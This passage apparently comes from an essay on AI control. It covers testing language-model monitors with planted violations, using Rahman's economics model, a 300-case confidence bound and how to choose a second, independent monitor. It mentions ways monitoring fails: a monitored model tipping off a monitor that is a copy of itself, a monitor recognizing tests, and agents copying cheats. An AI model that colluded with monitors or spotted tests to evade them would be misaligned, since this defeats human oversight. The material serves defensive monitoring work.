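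Someone therefore has to judge, and the judge may be a language model. One way to check the judge is to plant violations. David Rahman analyzed this approach in the economics paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). If workers nearly always behave, a lazy monitor can report "all fine" without looking and will nearly always be right. In Rahman's solution, the employer occasionally tells a worker in secret to break the rules, and rewards the monitor for reporting it.

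Suppose looking costs the monitor *c*, a correct report earns *R*, and a share *v* of cases are planted violations. If the workers otherwise behave, a monitor that looks gets *R* − *c* per case, while one that always reports "all fine" gets (1 − *v*)*R* on average. Looking is worthwhile if

*vR* ≥ *c*.

If violations occur in 1% of cases, the reward for catching one has to be at least 100 times the cost of checking a case. The scheme fails if the worker tips off the monitor, which may be a real risk when both are copies of one model and are used to cooperating.

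A language model may not respond to rewards as Rahman's monitor does, but planted violations are still useful for measuring it. A marketplace could set up simulated sellers, tell some of them to collude, and mix their records with real ones. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted cases, the marketplace can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of cases of that kind. This estimate doesn't cover forms of collusion that nobody thought to plant, and it is too optimistic if the monitor can recognize a test. The marketplace should also keep the planted records away from working agents, since the agents in Vaid's experiments copied even cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

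A second monitor based on a different model may catch what the first one misses, but it adds little if the two fail on the same cases. A team that acts on either monitor's flag also gets more false alarms. If each monitor has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%, which happens when their false alarms never coincide.

Coming from a different developer is weak evidence that a model will make independent mistakes, given what Goel and colleagues found. A much weaker model might make more distinctive mistakes, but it would also miss more violations. Developers can test for independence more directly with planted violations. If the first auditor misses 60 of 300 planted cases, a developer can give those 60 to each candidate for second auditor and choose the one that catches the most, even if another candidate has a better overall score.
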